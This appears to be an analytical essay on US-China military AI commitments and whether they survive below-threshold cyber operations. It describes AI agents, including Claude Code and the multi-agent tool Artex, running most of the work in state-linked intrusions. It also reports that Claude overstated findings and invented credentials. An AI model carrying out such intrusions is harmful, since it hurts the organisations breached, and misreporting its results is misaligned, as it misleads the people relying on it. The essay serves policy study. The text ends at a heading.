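# Can AI Agreements Between Rival States Survive Continuous Cyber Operations Short of War?

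## What have rival states agreed on military AI, and what counts as cyber competition short of war?

Military AI is software that armed forces use to pick out targets, sift intelligence, plan operations or, in principle, launch an attack without a person's approval. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and since 2023 their governments have occasionally discussed its dangers. These talks led to a first commitment in 2024, to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. In 2026 the two countries added a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

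Each government also accuses the other of hacking it. A White House memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, blamed Chinese entities for "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security had accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time.

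Neither government treats any of this as war, and neither has stopped negotiating because of it. That is a bit puzzling, because an agreement between rivals depends on what each believes the other does in secret, and every hack that comes to light is more evidence that the other side does a great deal in secret. But hacking is also one way a state finds out whether its rival is complying with an agreement. Whether AI agreements can last under these conditions depends heavily on the agreement, the type of hacking, and what counts as lasting.

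### What Washington and Beijing have agreed, by date

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI. Analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result. The White House described the talks as a way to improve AI safety, while Beijing listed AI alongside counter-narcotics as a subject for cooperation.

The United States and China held talks in Geneva in May 2024 that focused on military uses of AI and went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the delegations were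 mismatched because the Americans came to manage a technical risk, whereas the Chinese seem to have valued the dialogue mostly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks. If that's right, Beijing has a reason to keep talking even when the talks produce nothing, but also to walk out when the relationship sours over something unrelated.

The first substantive commitment came in Lima in November 2024, at what was probably Biden and Xi's last meeting as presidents. They agreed that any decision to launch a nuclear weapon must stay under "human control". *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon* quotes that phrase from the White House, and the Chinese government's own summary made the same point. Both governments put the commitment in writing, which is not true of some of what followed. But the commitment is narrow, because it covers the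 decision to use the weapons and not the early-warning and planning systems that would shape that decision. It also gives neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

Trump then returned to office, and official talks devoted to AI lapsed until the Beijing summit of May 2026, when the two sides agreed to a new round on AI safety. Two months later, Chow (2026) could still report few details in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Officials in both countries had grown more worried since April, when the US company Anthropic released its Mythos model, which had an unprecedented capacity for cyberattacks. The summit also set up a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets the board's scope as limited to "non-sensitive goods", excluding AI, military technology and export controls.

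Chow also reported that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and where it fails. Chu argued that if the United States shut itself out, it would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". On this view, the safety dialogue is also a way to collect intelligence. Chinese officials could presumably have read Chu's argument, since it appeared in the *South China Morning Post*.

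Before Xi's return visit to Washington in September, *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Nikkei report on what each side wanted from the visit. Washington's top priority was curbing AI-directed cyberattacks, while Beijing wanted to revisit the export controls that keep it from buying high-end chips. The report relies on anonymous sources describing plans, so it doesn't establish what the leaders discussed. But neither item concerns limits on either side's own military AI, which is consistent with what came out of the visit.

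The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term took place just before the summit, as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. The venue may matter more than the rhetoric. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in 2024, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it in 2026. If the trade negotiations collapse, the AI talks could plausibly collapse with them, and in September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months.

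Both governments described the summit's results on AI in a few sentences, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026). The United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The two texts differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November". China's State Council wrote "AI" and "in November", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

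Nobody has explained publicly what the incident channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. If "incident" means a model that escapes its developer's control, both governments have an obvious interest in a quick warning. If it includes cyberattacks that a state directs with AI, governments would be expected to report their own covert operations, which they won't do.

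The November talks were supposed to supply some of the missing details. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that work on a new round had begun and that Washington and Beijing were building a direct line for warnings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He also expected to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary had listed neither. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to Chinese state television, set out a different agenda in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a common grading of AI risks; rules on which incidents to report and how fast, with some consequence for failing to report; and a wider role for China and other countries in governing AI.

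It is unclear whether the dialogue met. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for it. A week later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece about what the dialogue should take up next, still described it as scheduled for November. This is weak evidence because the caption may have been out of date, and a session in the last days of the month remains possible. No result from such a session has come to light.

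In November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In public there, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi also urged the two countries to keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The account of the military part comes from Bessent, who described it on television on 20 November. Voice of America reported that month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written statement released after the talks contained it.

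The only source for the wording is Bessent's memory, and he gave two versions, both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. These are different commitments, since software that recommends a single target for a single drone falls under the first but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also a weaker word than the "control" of 2024, because an officer with ten seconds to click "approve" is involved but may not be in control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

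The second version also barely covers hacking. An AI agent that spends three weeks inside a foreign ministry's mail server is not launching a major military operation in any ordinary sense, so both countries could automate nearly all of their cyber operations and still comply with the wording of the Shenzhen understanding. Treasury Secretary Bessent seemed comfortable with this separation. In the same interview, he said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, and that American labs needed to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. This is a claim of insulation, meaning that a dispute in one area won't end an agreement in another, and so far it rests on one official's word. Beijing also didn't get what it wanted in the bargaining over chips, as the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again in the week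 of the summit.

### Channels, promises and verified limits

A commitment to maintain a communication channel obliges the parties, at most, to pass on messages and answer when the other side calls. With declared restraint, a state promises to limit its own conduct, but the other side has no agreed way to check. With verified limits, the parties also agree on a way to gather evidence of whether each of them complies.

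| Date | Commitment | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Declared restraint | Written summaries from both governments |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | Communication channel | Written summaries from both governments |
| September 2026 | AI incident channel | Communication channel | Written summaries from both governments, with no published staffing or threshold |
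| September 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communications | Communication channel | A Chinese statement that the two sides will sign one |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Declared restraint | Bessent's spoken account |
| None | Limits on AI with agreed checks | Verified limits | Proposals only |

The last row contains the most ambitious proposals. Researchers have suggested, for instance, capping the computation a developer may use to train a model, with inspectors or monitoring equipment in data centres to confirm compliance. No official proposal comes close to this. The nearest current ideas are Bessent's pre-release checks and a similar suggestion in the Caixin piece by Gilad Abiri, who wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Either could begin as parallel domestic rules, with neither side inspecting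 the other.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, favours exchanges on incident reporting and on methods for evaluating models, but says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Washington and Moscow have no comparable bilateral commitment on AI, although they have half a century of verified limits on nuclear weapons.

### Cyber operations below the threshold

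A below-threshold cyber operation is a state's intrusion, theft, disruption or preparation in another state's networks that neither side treats as an armed attack. The line depends on how the two governments behave, so it can move without any change in the hacking, as when a government decides to call an intrusion an attack. Four kinds of operation matter here.

- Espionage copies secrets for a government's own use. When hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, a breach that American officials blamed on China, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, remarked in 2015 that the United States would have done the same given the chance.
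- Theft of technology takes designs, code or trained models in order to catch up commercially or militarily. The Kratsios memo alleges this kind.
- Pre-positioning gains lasting access to an adversary's infrastructure so that the intruder could disrupt it later. The usual example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that US agencies found inside American energy, water and communications systems.
- Limited disruption switches something off for a while without casualties or lasting damage. US Cyber Command did this around the 2018 midterm elections, when it cut off the internet access of a Russian company that ran influence campaigns on social media.

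International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack", which lawyers generally take to require effects on the scale of a conventional military strike. Most hacking between governments falls well short of that.

The four kinds are harder to tell apart in a real network than on paper. Intruders can use the same foothold to read files this year and shut down a pumping station next year, and a defender who finds the foothold usually can't tell what they intend. Military AI makes this worse. American engineers who found Chinese intruders in a system that helps plan strikes might not know whether the intruders were stealing the model, checking that a human really approves its decisions, or preparing to sabotage it. Checking for human approval might even help an agreement if it reassured Beijing, but preparing sabotage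 could start a war.

### Three senses of survival

An agreement can survive in the sense that it stays formally in force, meaning nobody has withdrawn and it hasn't expired. It can also survive in the sense that the parties comply with it, or that it still serves its purpose, whether that is to prevent a misunderstanding, reassure a rival or limit a dangerous capability.

An agreement's formal status often differs from how it works in practice. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the US Defense Secretary asked for a call with China's defence minister, and by the Pentagon's account Beijing declined. The channel between the two ministries still existed, but it failed when it was needed, in a dispute over spying. A treaty can also shape policy without being ratified. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union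 on long-range nuclear weapons, yet both countries said they would observe its main limits, and Washington kept that policy until 1986.

The commitments of 2024 and 2026 can easily survive in the first sense. The Shenzhen understanding has no text and no end date, so there is nothing to withdraw from, and it could stay in force for decades while both armies ignore it. Compliance is harder to judge, because an outside observer can't see who, or what, approved a strike. Survival in the third sense depends partly on belief, because the 2024 nuclear statement reassures Beijing only as long as Beijing thinks an American president, not a program, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A hack could damage that belief without either side breaking its promise, for instance if Chinese intruders found planning software in an American command system and misunderstood its purpose.

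## What has AI changed in cyber operations between states?

States hacked each other at scale before AI could do any of the work. Of the four Chinese operations that drew the most attention between November 2025 and December 2026, two apparently relied on conventional software, so they are a useful baseline. In the other two, hackers handed much of the work to AI agents, which are language models that run software tools on their own, step by step, towards a goal a person has set.

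### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 the American developer Anthropic found that hackers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions, spent ten days mapping the operation and banned the accounts as it found them.

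Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved a few decisive steps, such as the move from scouting a network to breaking into it and the choice of which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Humans were "involved" in this campaign by the loose standard of the Shenzhen understanding.

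Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Models have improved much since then, and this problem has probably shrunk. A bigger problem for diplomats is that Anthropic didn't publish its evidence for attributing the operation to the Chinese state, so outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

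### Two operations that apparently needed no AI agents

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, making both inoperable, according to MeriTalk. QScan searched the internet for weak points and tried to exploit them, and QTRouter disguised where the hackers' traffic came from. A group called QTFY, which worked for a company in Nanjing, had built both.

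The fullest account is *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, the NSA and US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force, covering May 2018 to June 2026. In May 2024 the group took data from more than 300 organisations worldwide, including American defence contractors, and on a single day that year QScan processed over two million scanning and break-in tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Dark models* that human engineers had industrialised this kind of reconnaissance before anyone thought of giving it to an AI agent.

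The advisory also makes an unusually detailed public case for attribution. The Nanjing company had business relationships with units of China's Ministry of State Security, some of its hackers had served in the Chinese military, and technical traces indicated that Chinese government personnel in several places had used QTRouter. But the advisory doesn't establish that a ministry official asked for any particular intrusion.

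The Justice Department's first press release wrongly called every agency on its list a victim, and news reports repeated the claim, including CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over 'state-sponsored' charges* (The News International, 2026) reported that the department corrected the statement two days later, because the FBI's affidavit had claimed only that the group targeted all of the agencies and compromised some. According to the advisory's timeline, the scan of the Senate's network in March 2026 failed. China's Foreign Ministry had already dismissed the accusations as lacking evidence. The error doesn't clear QTFY, but it suggests how easily a government could overstate an incident to its rival in the first hours, when the message would matter most.

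The other operation without reported AI belongs to Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group known for pre-positioning in American infrastructure. In early 2024 US authorities broke up a network of hijacked devices that the group had used to hide its activity. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes findings by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, that the group had been passing its traffic through short chains of hijacked routers and other equipment since late 2023. The group built these chains in under two minutes and took them apart after sessions averaging about four hours.

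Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms providers, defence contractors and organisations in water, energy, rail and aviation, and warned that its observations were not a complete count. DiMolfetta (2026) also reports in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that, according to sources, the operation had affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

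The two cases also show the limits of takedowns. A court order could disable QScan and QTRouter because their software contained fixed addresses, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). Uren expected Beijing to keep using such networks anyway because they are too useful to give up. Volt Typhoon had already adapted to one takedown, and its new chains have no centre that a court could seize.

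### Artex, from a security tester's tool to breaches in Washington

On 26 July 2026, a Chinese engineer who publishes as Autumn-27 released Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub, describing it as a tool for organisations to test their own defences. Artex uses outside AI models, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, rather than one of its own, and sets up a team of agents that each carry out part of an intrusion.

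Within ten weeks, hackers had used Artex against real targets. At least nine South Korean banks reported attacks from late September or were named as targets in local reports. The American security firm CrowdStrike said on 7 October that the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China who had used Artex with Claude Code, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Autumn-27 withdrew the code the next day and disclaimed responsibility for unlawful use.

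Chinese state hackers had also started using Artex. In October, Arghire (2026) reported in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* that a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 had compromised a service of the American software company ConnectWise, then used Artex against hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of their networks. Microsoft has also tied Artex to Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state-aligned group.

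The *New York Times* reported in November that the CIA and other American spy agencies had discovered a breach of an intelligence system, and on 4 December that US officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China were behind it. The system is unclassified and analyses intelligence from public sources, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

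Officials were less sure about two further breaches. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Times* report that some officials and outside experts believed hackers linked to China had probably also used Artex against the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country consult. It was unclear how much damage any of the breaches had done.

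The claim about the CIA's system rests on anonymous officials. It is backed in part by SpyCloud, a Texas security company that gave the *Times* its research on a server the hackers appeared to have rented. The Chinese Embassy hadn't answered a request for comment when Reuters reported the story, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), though Beijing routinely denies such allegations.

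### What China accuses the United States of

China's accusations against the United States resemble those the United States makes against China. When Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian rejected the QTFY charges on 27 August, he brought up the National Time Service Center again. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes him accusing the US National Security Agency of going beyond spying and preparing a capability to disrupt the centre. That would be pre-positioning, which Washington also accuses Volt Typhoon of. Lin said the United States had never responded.

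In the article, an unnamed expert also said that a group called NightEagle, supposedly operating from the United States, had stolen secrets since 2023 from Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology, AI and defence. In one case, it reportedly stole one organisation's emails for nearly a year. The Chinese security company 360 said it had found several major attacks in 2025 by North American groups on Chinese energy, telecoms and transport operators. It also said it had found clues linking an NSA hacking unit to attacks on that year's Asian Winter Games in Harbin.

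The evidence in the article is thin because it comes from an anonymous expert, a domestic security firm and a government that stands to gain from the story. But the contrast between long American advisories and short Chinese accusations doesn't show that only one side does this. Governments publish evidence about their rivals' operations and keep quiet about their own, so the English-language record leans heavily towards Chinese hacking. The accusation against NightEagle comes closest to involving military AI. The expert claimed that the group took a particular interest in AI for China's aerospace sector, the kind of programme that an agreement on military AI might one day cover.

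### What AI changes, and what it leaves alone

The clearest change is that one group can run more intrusions at once. US officials believe AI probably let the hackers break into several agencies in quick succession. Lee cites a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and writing malicious code.

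Taiwan's National Security Bureau recorded a smaller rise, from 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 to 2.63 million in 2025, an increase of less than 10%. Its count measures something different from the earlier one, because it treats a failed automated probe the same as a skilled intrusion. It also stops before 2026, when most of the reported AI attacks took place.

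Defenders have less time to react. In some Artex intrusions, the hackers gained privileged access in under three hours, according to Microsoft figures in an FBI alert of 13 November. On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to largely automated attacks in general. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI advised organisations to let software isolate affected systems and cancel stolen credentials on its own, and to have staff review the response afterwards.

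If an intrusion takes three hours and the first response is automatic, the attack will often be over before an official in Washington or Beijing has found the right person in the other capital. The incident channel that the two governments set up in September would therefore rarely help them stop an incident, though it could help them explain one afterwards.

The evidence that AI has made hacking cheaper is mostly indirect. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that groups with less experience and fewer resources may now be able to mount large attacks, and that the Chinese hackers it investigated had mainly used freely available security tools. The South Korean case fits, if CrowdStrike is right that one person was behind it. Cheaper hacking probably changes less for wealthy states, because China and the United States could already afford to hack whatever they most wanted to. But it may lead them to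 hack minor agencies that weren't worth a month of a skilled team's time, if an AI agent can do the work in an afternoon.

Speed seems to come at the expense of stealth. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber company Twenty, argues that hackers who use AI tools give up both stealth and depth. Anthropic's case is consistent with this, since the hackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them. Volt Typhoon instead put great effort into staying hidden. A state could easily do both, using noisy agents to collect data in bulk and patient people to get into a power grid. This evidence is subject to a selection effect, though, because investigators find the noisy AI attacks and any quiet ones would be missing from the public record.

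People still make the decisions, and in the case Anthropic reported, humans chose the targets. The new tools also mostly exploit old weaknesses. Artex, for example, typically launches large numbers of attacks on publicly known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. Contractors with ordinary software can reach hundreds of organisations without AI agents, as QTFY's record shows.

### Who answers for an Artex attack?

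Analysts have traditionally recognised a hacking group partly by its tools. If a piece of malware had appeared only in one group's operations, finding it in a new victim's network was good evidence that the group had been there. Finding a tool that anyone can download does not provide such evidence.

By 9 November, researchers had found more than 1,400 Artex installations exposed on the internet, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Cox (2026) found in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that its users include spies and people who hack for money, and that several people offer copies to anyone who wants one. Another country's intelligence service could use the same copies, perhaps hoping that investigators will blame China.

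YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) described a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on a tampered copy of Artex whose backdoor gives outsiders control of the computer running it. Users downloaded this copy about 9,000 times. The researchers knew of no case where anyone had used the backdoor against a victim. But if someone did, an attack could come from a Chinese hacker's computer without the hacker's knowledge.

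Lee also worries about the models. Anthropic caught the hackers because they were using Claude on its own systems, where it could see them, but an open model such as DeepSeek can run on a hacker's own machines, where no company is watching. In July 2026, up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems for four days, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a culprit, and Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the attack, couldn't determine which model had run it.

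Attribution is still possible. CrowdStrike had a suspect in the South Korean case within about two weeks, and American officials grew more confident about the CIA breach within a month. Investigators can learn from what the hackers rent, whom they target and what mistakes they make. But those clues emerge more slowly and are less certain than a familiar tool, and they are often held by private companies or intelligence agencies that don't want to reveal how they got them.

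Suppose investigators establish that someone used Artex against an American agency. Autumn-27 wrote the tool, other programmers adapted it and kept it available, an American or Chinese company may have supplied the model, and a hacker chose the target. These facts alone would not make the Chinese state responsible. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what private hackers do mainly if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Washington would therefore need to find out who commissioned the attack, and the software's Chinese origin is very weak evidence of that.

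Beijing might still bear some responsibility for attacks it didn't order. In 2015 UN members endorsed a voluntary norm that states shouldn't knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The norm applies only if a state knows about the acts. When reporters asked about the South Korean banks in October, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the ministry wasn't familiar with the case.

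Autumn-27 took Artex's code down after less than eleven weeks, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition remained in use. Even a government that sincerely wanted to suppress the tool could no longer recall it. An agreement banning such a tool would therefore be nearly useless, whereas a state could, in principle, keep a promise about whom its own services and contractors may attack.

### The operations and the summits on one timeline

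The dates in the right-hand column follow the accounts of whoever made the accusation.

| Date | Talks and commitments | Operations and accusations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva talks on AI | QTFY takes data from more than 300 organisations |
| September to November 2024 | Lima commitment on nuclear weapons (November) | QTFY attacks three Energy Department laboratories (September) |
| September to November 2025 | No official talks devoted to AI | Anthropic detects the AI-run campaign (September) and discloses it (November); China accuses the NSA over its time service (October) |
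| March to June 2026 | Beijing summit agrees to a new round on AI (May) | QTFY scans the Senate's network (March) and a US election system (June), and fails to get into either |
| July and August 2026 | Run-up to Xi's visit to Washington | AI agents attack Taiwan's government; Artex appears; the US seizes QTFY's domains |
| September 2026 | Washington summit agrees on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Artex attacks on South Korean banks begin |
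| October 2026 | Preparations for a November dialogue | Autumn-27 withdraws Artex; Black Lotus Labs publishes its findings on Volt Typhoon |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military AI | FBI alert on Artex; first report of the breach at the CIA and other spy agencies |
| December 2026 | No result of the November dialogue has come to light | Officials link the CIA breach to China with more confidence |

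The operations continued during the talks. Volt Typhoon's new network was running before the Geneva meeting and through every summit since. The operations broke no promise, because no AI commitment between the two governments covers hacking.

The evidence that the talks can withstand the operations is weaker. The seizure of QTFY's domains only weeks before Xi's visit didn't prevent it, and Lin Jian paired his denial with a call for dialogue between equals on cybersecurity. Hacking may even have been a reason to meet, since curbing AI-directed attacks was reportedly Washington's top priority for the visit. The two leaders also had tariffs and chips to discuss, so it's hard to tell whether the AI talks survived on their own merits or because they were attached to other talks that both sides wanted more.

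There has been little chance to see how the most serious accusation will affect AI diplomacy. Officials publicly expressed confidence about the CIA breach two weeks after Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding, and there has been no summit since. The September channels are about three months old. The Lima commitment has lasted two years, but for most of that time the two governments held no official AI talks that a hacking scandal could have interrupted.

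## Does cyber persistence theory leave room for agreements?

Cyber persistence theory, a theory of why rivals hack each other constantly without going to war, gives some reason to expect that certain kinds of agreement would survive a serious hacking scandal. *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, argues that states in cyberspace mostly take whatever their rivals have left exposed, and seldom try to threaten or deter one another. The book is about cyber operations in general, so applying it to AI agreements is mostly inference.

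### From interconnection to agreed competition

The theory begins with how states make themselves secure. Harknett (2023), in *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments*, argues that nuclear deterrence works because nobody can dispute the damage a nuclear war would do, so leaders can foresee the outcome and hold back. Leaders cannot foresee the outcome of a conventional war in this way, and generals at Verdun could always order another offensive the next day. In cyberspace a state can defend itself only temporarily, because blocking today's intrusion hardly reduces the attacker's capacity to try again tomorrow.

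The reasons are technical. Rival states use the same global network, so they are in constant contact. According to the Lowy Institute's review, the book describes cyberspace as "macro-resilient" but "micro-vulnerable", meaning that the whole rarely fails, but a skilled intruder can break into almost any part of it. Because software changes all the time, new weaknesses keep appearing as engineers fix old ones. Whoever finds a weakness first, to exploit it or to fix it, has the advantage. A state that waits for attacks will often learn of them only after it has suffered the loss.

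States therefore gain by exploitation, without making demands or threats. Fischerkeller (2020), in *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, compares this to seizing a small piece of territory and daring the owner to start a war over it. An intruder copies some files and keeps the gain because the victim doesn't notice, or can't or won't respond. Each theft may matter little on its own, but they accumulate. The paper cites a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that Chinese hackers who stole intellectual property kept access to a network for 356 days on average.

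Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, give two main reasons why states that gain so much from hacking don't go on to destructive attacks. A destructive cyberwar would probably be long and expensive and settle little. It would also give the victim a legal ground for replying with conventional weapons, and the attraction of hacking is that it brings advantages without a war. They call the resulting restraint agreed competition, a tacit understanding that rivals may operate against each other in cyberspace as long as they stay below armed conflict. They adapted the idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who wrote about limited wars in which both sides observe limits they may never have discussed.

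The finer rules are supposed to emerge through tacit bargaining, a concept from the economist Thomas Schelling in which each side learns what the other will tolerate from its conduct, without any talks. *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) gives the example of North Korea, which steals money online while the United States tries to stop it. On the public evidence, neither has tampered with the integrity of a currency, a step that could bring down the global financial system. The example isn't very convincing, because North Korea needs the money it steals to hold its value and so would have had a reason to hold back without any bargaining.

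The two authors accept that agreed competition could break down if one state kept losing, because that state might conclude that only something equivalent to an armed attack could reverse its decline relative to its rivals. They therefore advise a state with a sustained advantage to hold back. In their 2018 paper, this is the only situation in which the structure of cyberspace encourages restraint.

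### The American doctrine built on the theory

US Cyber Command adopted the doctrine of persistent engagement in 2018. It commits American forces to operate continuously against adversaries and to disrupt attacks as close as possible to their source. In an early case, the command cut the Russian influence company off from the internet during that year's midterm elections. Other work is more defensive, such as publishing samples of adversaries' malware so that anyone can block it.

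The theory describes how connected states behave and why, while the doctrine is one government's policy. Some people accept one and reject the other. Miller and Pollard (2019), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, endorse the doctrine but think that "agreed competition" is a bad description of the world. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, in a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, accept that rivals compete persistently at a low level, but oppose the doctrine because they fear it will disturb that pattern.

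Some of the same people also shaped both the theory and the doctrine. Harknett was a scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, and officials consulted him in drafting the doctrine's core concepts. American conduct since 2018 is therefore weak evidence for the theory, since Cyber Command was partly acting on the theorists' advice. The conduct of China, Russia and North Korea is better evidence.

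A president could abandon persistent engagement at any time, perhaps as part of a bargain. But if cyber persistence theory is right, the hacking would continue, because every connected state would still have the same incentive to hack.

### What follows for AI agreements

Fischerkeller does address promises in the 2020 article, where he argues that declaring red lines does little to stop exploitation, because the temptation comes from flaws in software and not from vague rules. His example is EternalBlue, a flaw that became public in April 2017. Within seven months, hackers had used it for ransomware, a purely destructive attack disguised as ransomware, bank fraud and cryptocurrency mining. No government could have listed the forbidden uses in time. But Fischerkeller was criticising warnings that one government issues on its own, so extending his point to negotiated agreements, in which both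 sides give something up, is an inference.

Agreements on subjects other than cyber operations should be able to last, because rivals already avoid armed conflict while they hack each other, and each knows that the other does it. A government should learn little from a newly exposed intrusion that it hadn't assumed when it signed. Agreements that require restraint in cyberspace should erode, because the side that holds back gives up the initiative and can rarely tell whether its rival is holding back too. The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking, which later faded, is the obvious case to check.

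Military AI falls into both groups because the same model can help plan a campaign and break into a network. The table applies the theory to commitments that Washington and Beijing have made or might consider. Everything in the last column is inference.

| Commitment | What it would cost in cyberspace | Prospects if the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing directly | Can last |
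| Human involvement in major military operations | Very little, since an intrusion is hardly ever a major operation | Can last |
| AI incident channel | Little, unless states must report their own operations | Can last as a channel for accidents |
| Human approval for each step of an AI-run intrusion | Speed and scale | Should erode |
| No hacking of each other's AI developers | Access to some of the most valuable targets | Should erode |
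| Cap on the computation used to train a model | Possibly a great deal, since the cap would also limit hacking ability | Depends on whether governments value the model more for hacking or for other work |

The warning about a state that keeps losing complicates this. If one country's AI gave it a lasting lead in hacking, under the theory it would have a reason to show restraint, and an agreement would be one way to do so. But its government would first have to believe the lead was secure. Washington doesn't seem to think so, judging by Bessent's argument in November that American labs must stay ahead as a defence against Chinese models.

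### Does the calm come from cyberspace or from the times?

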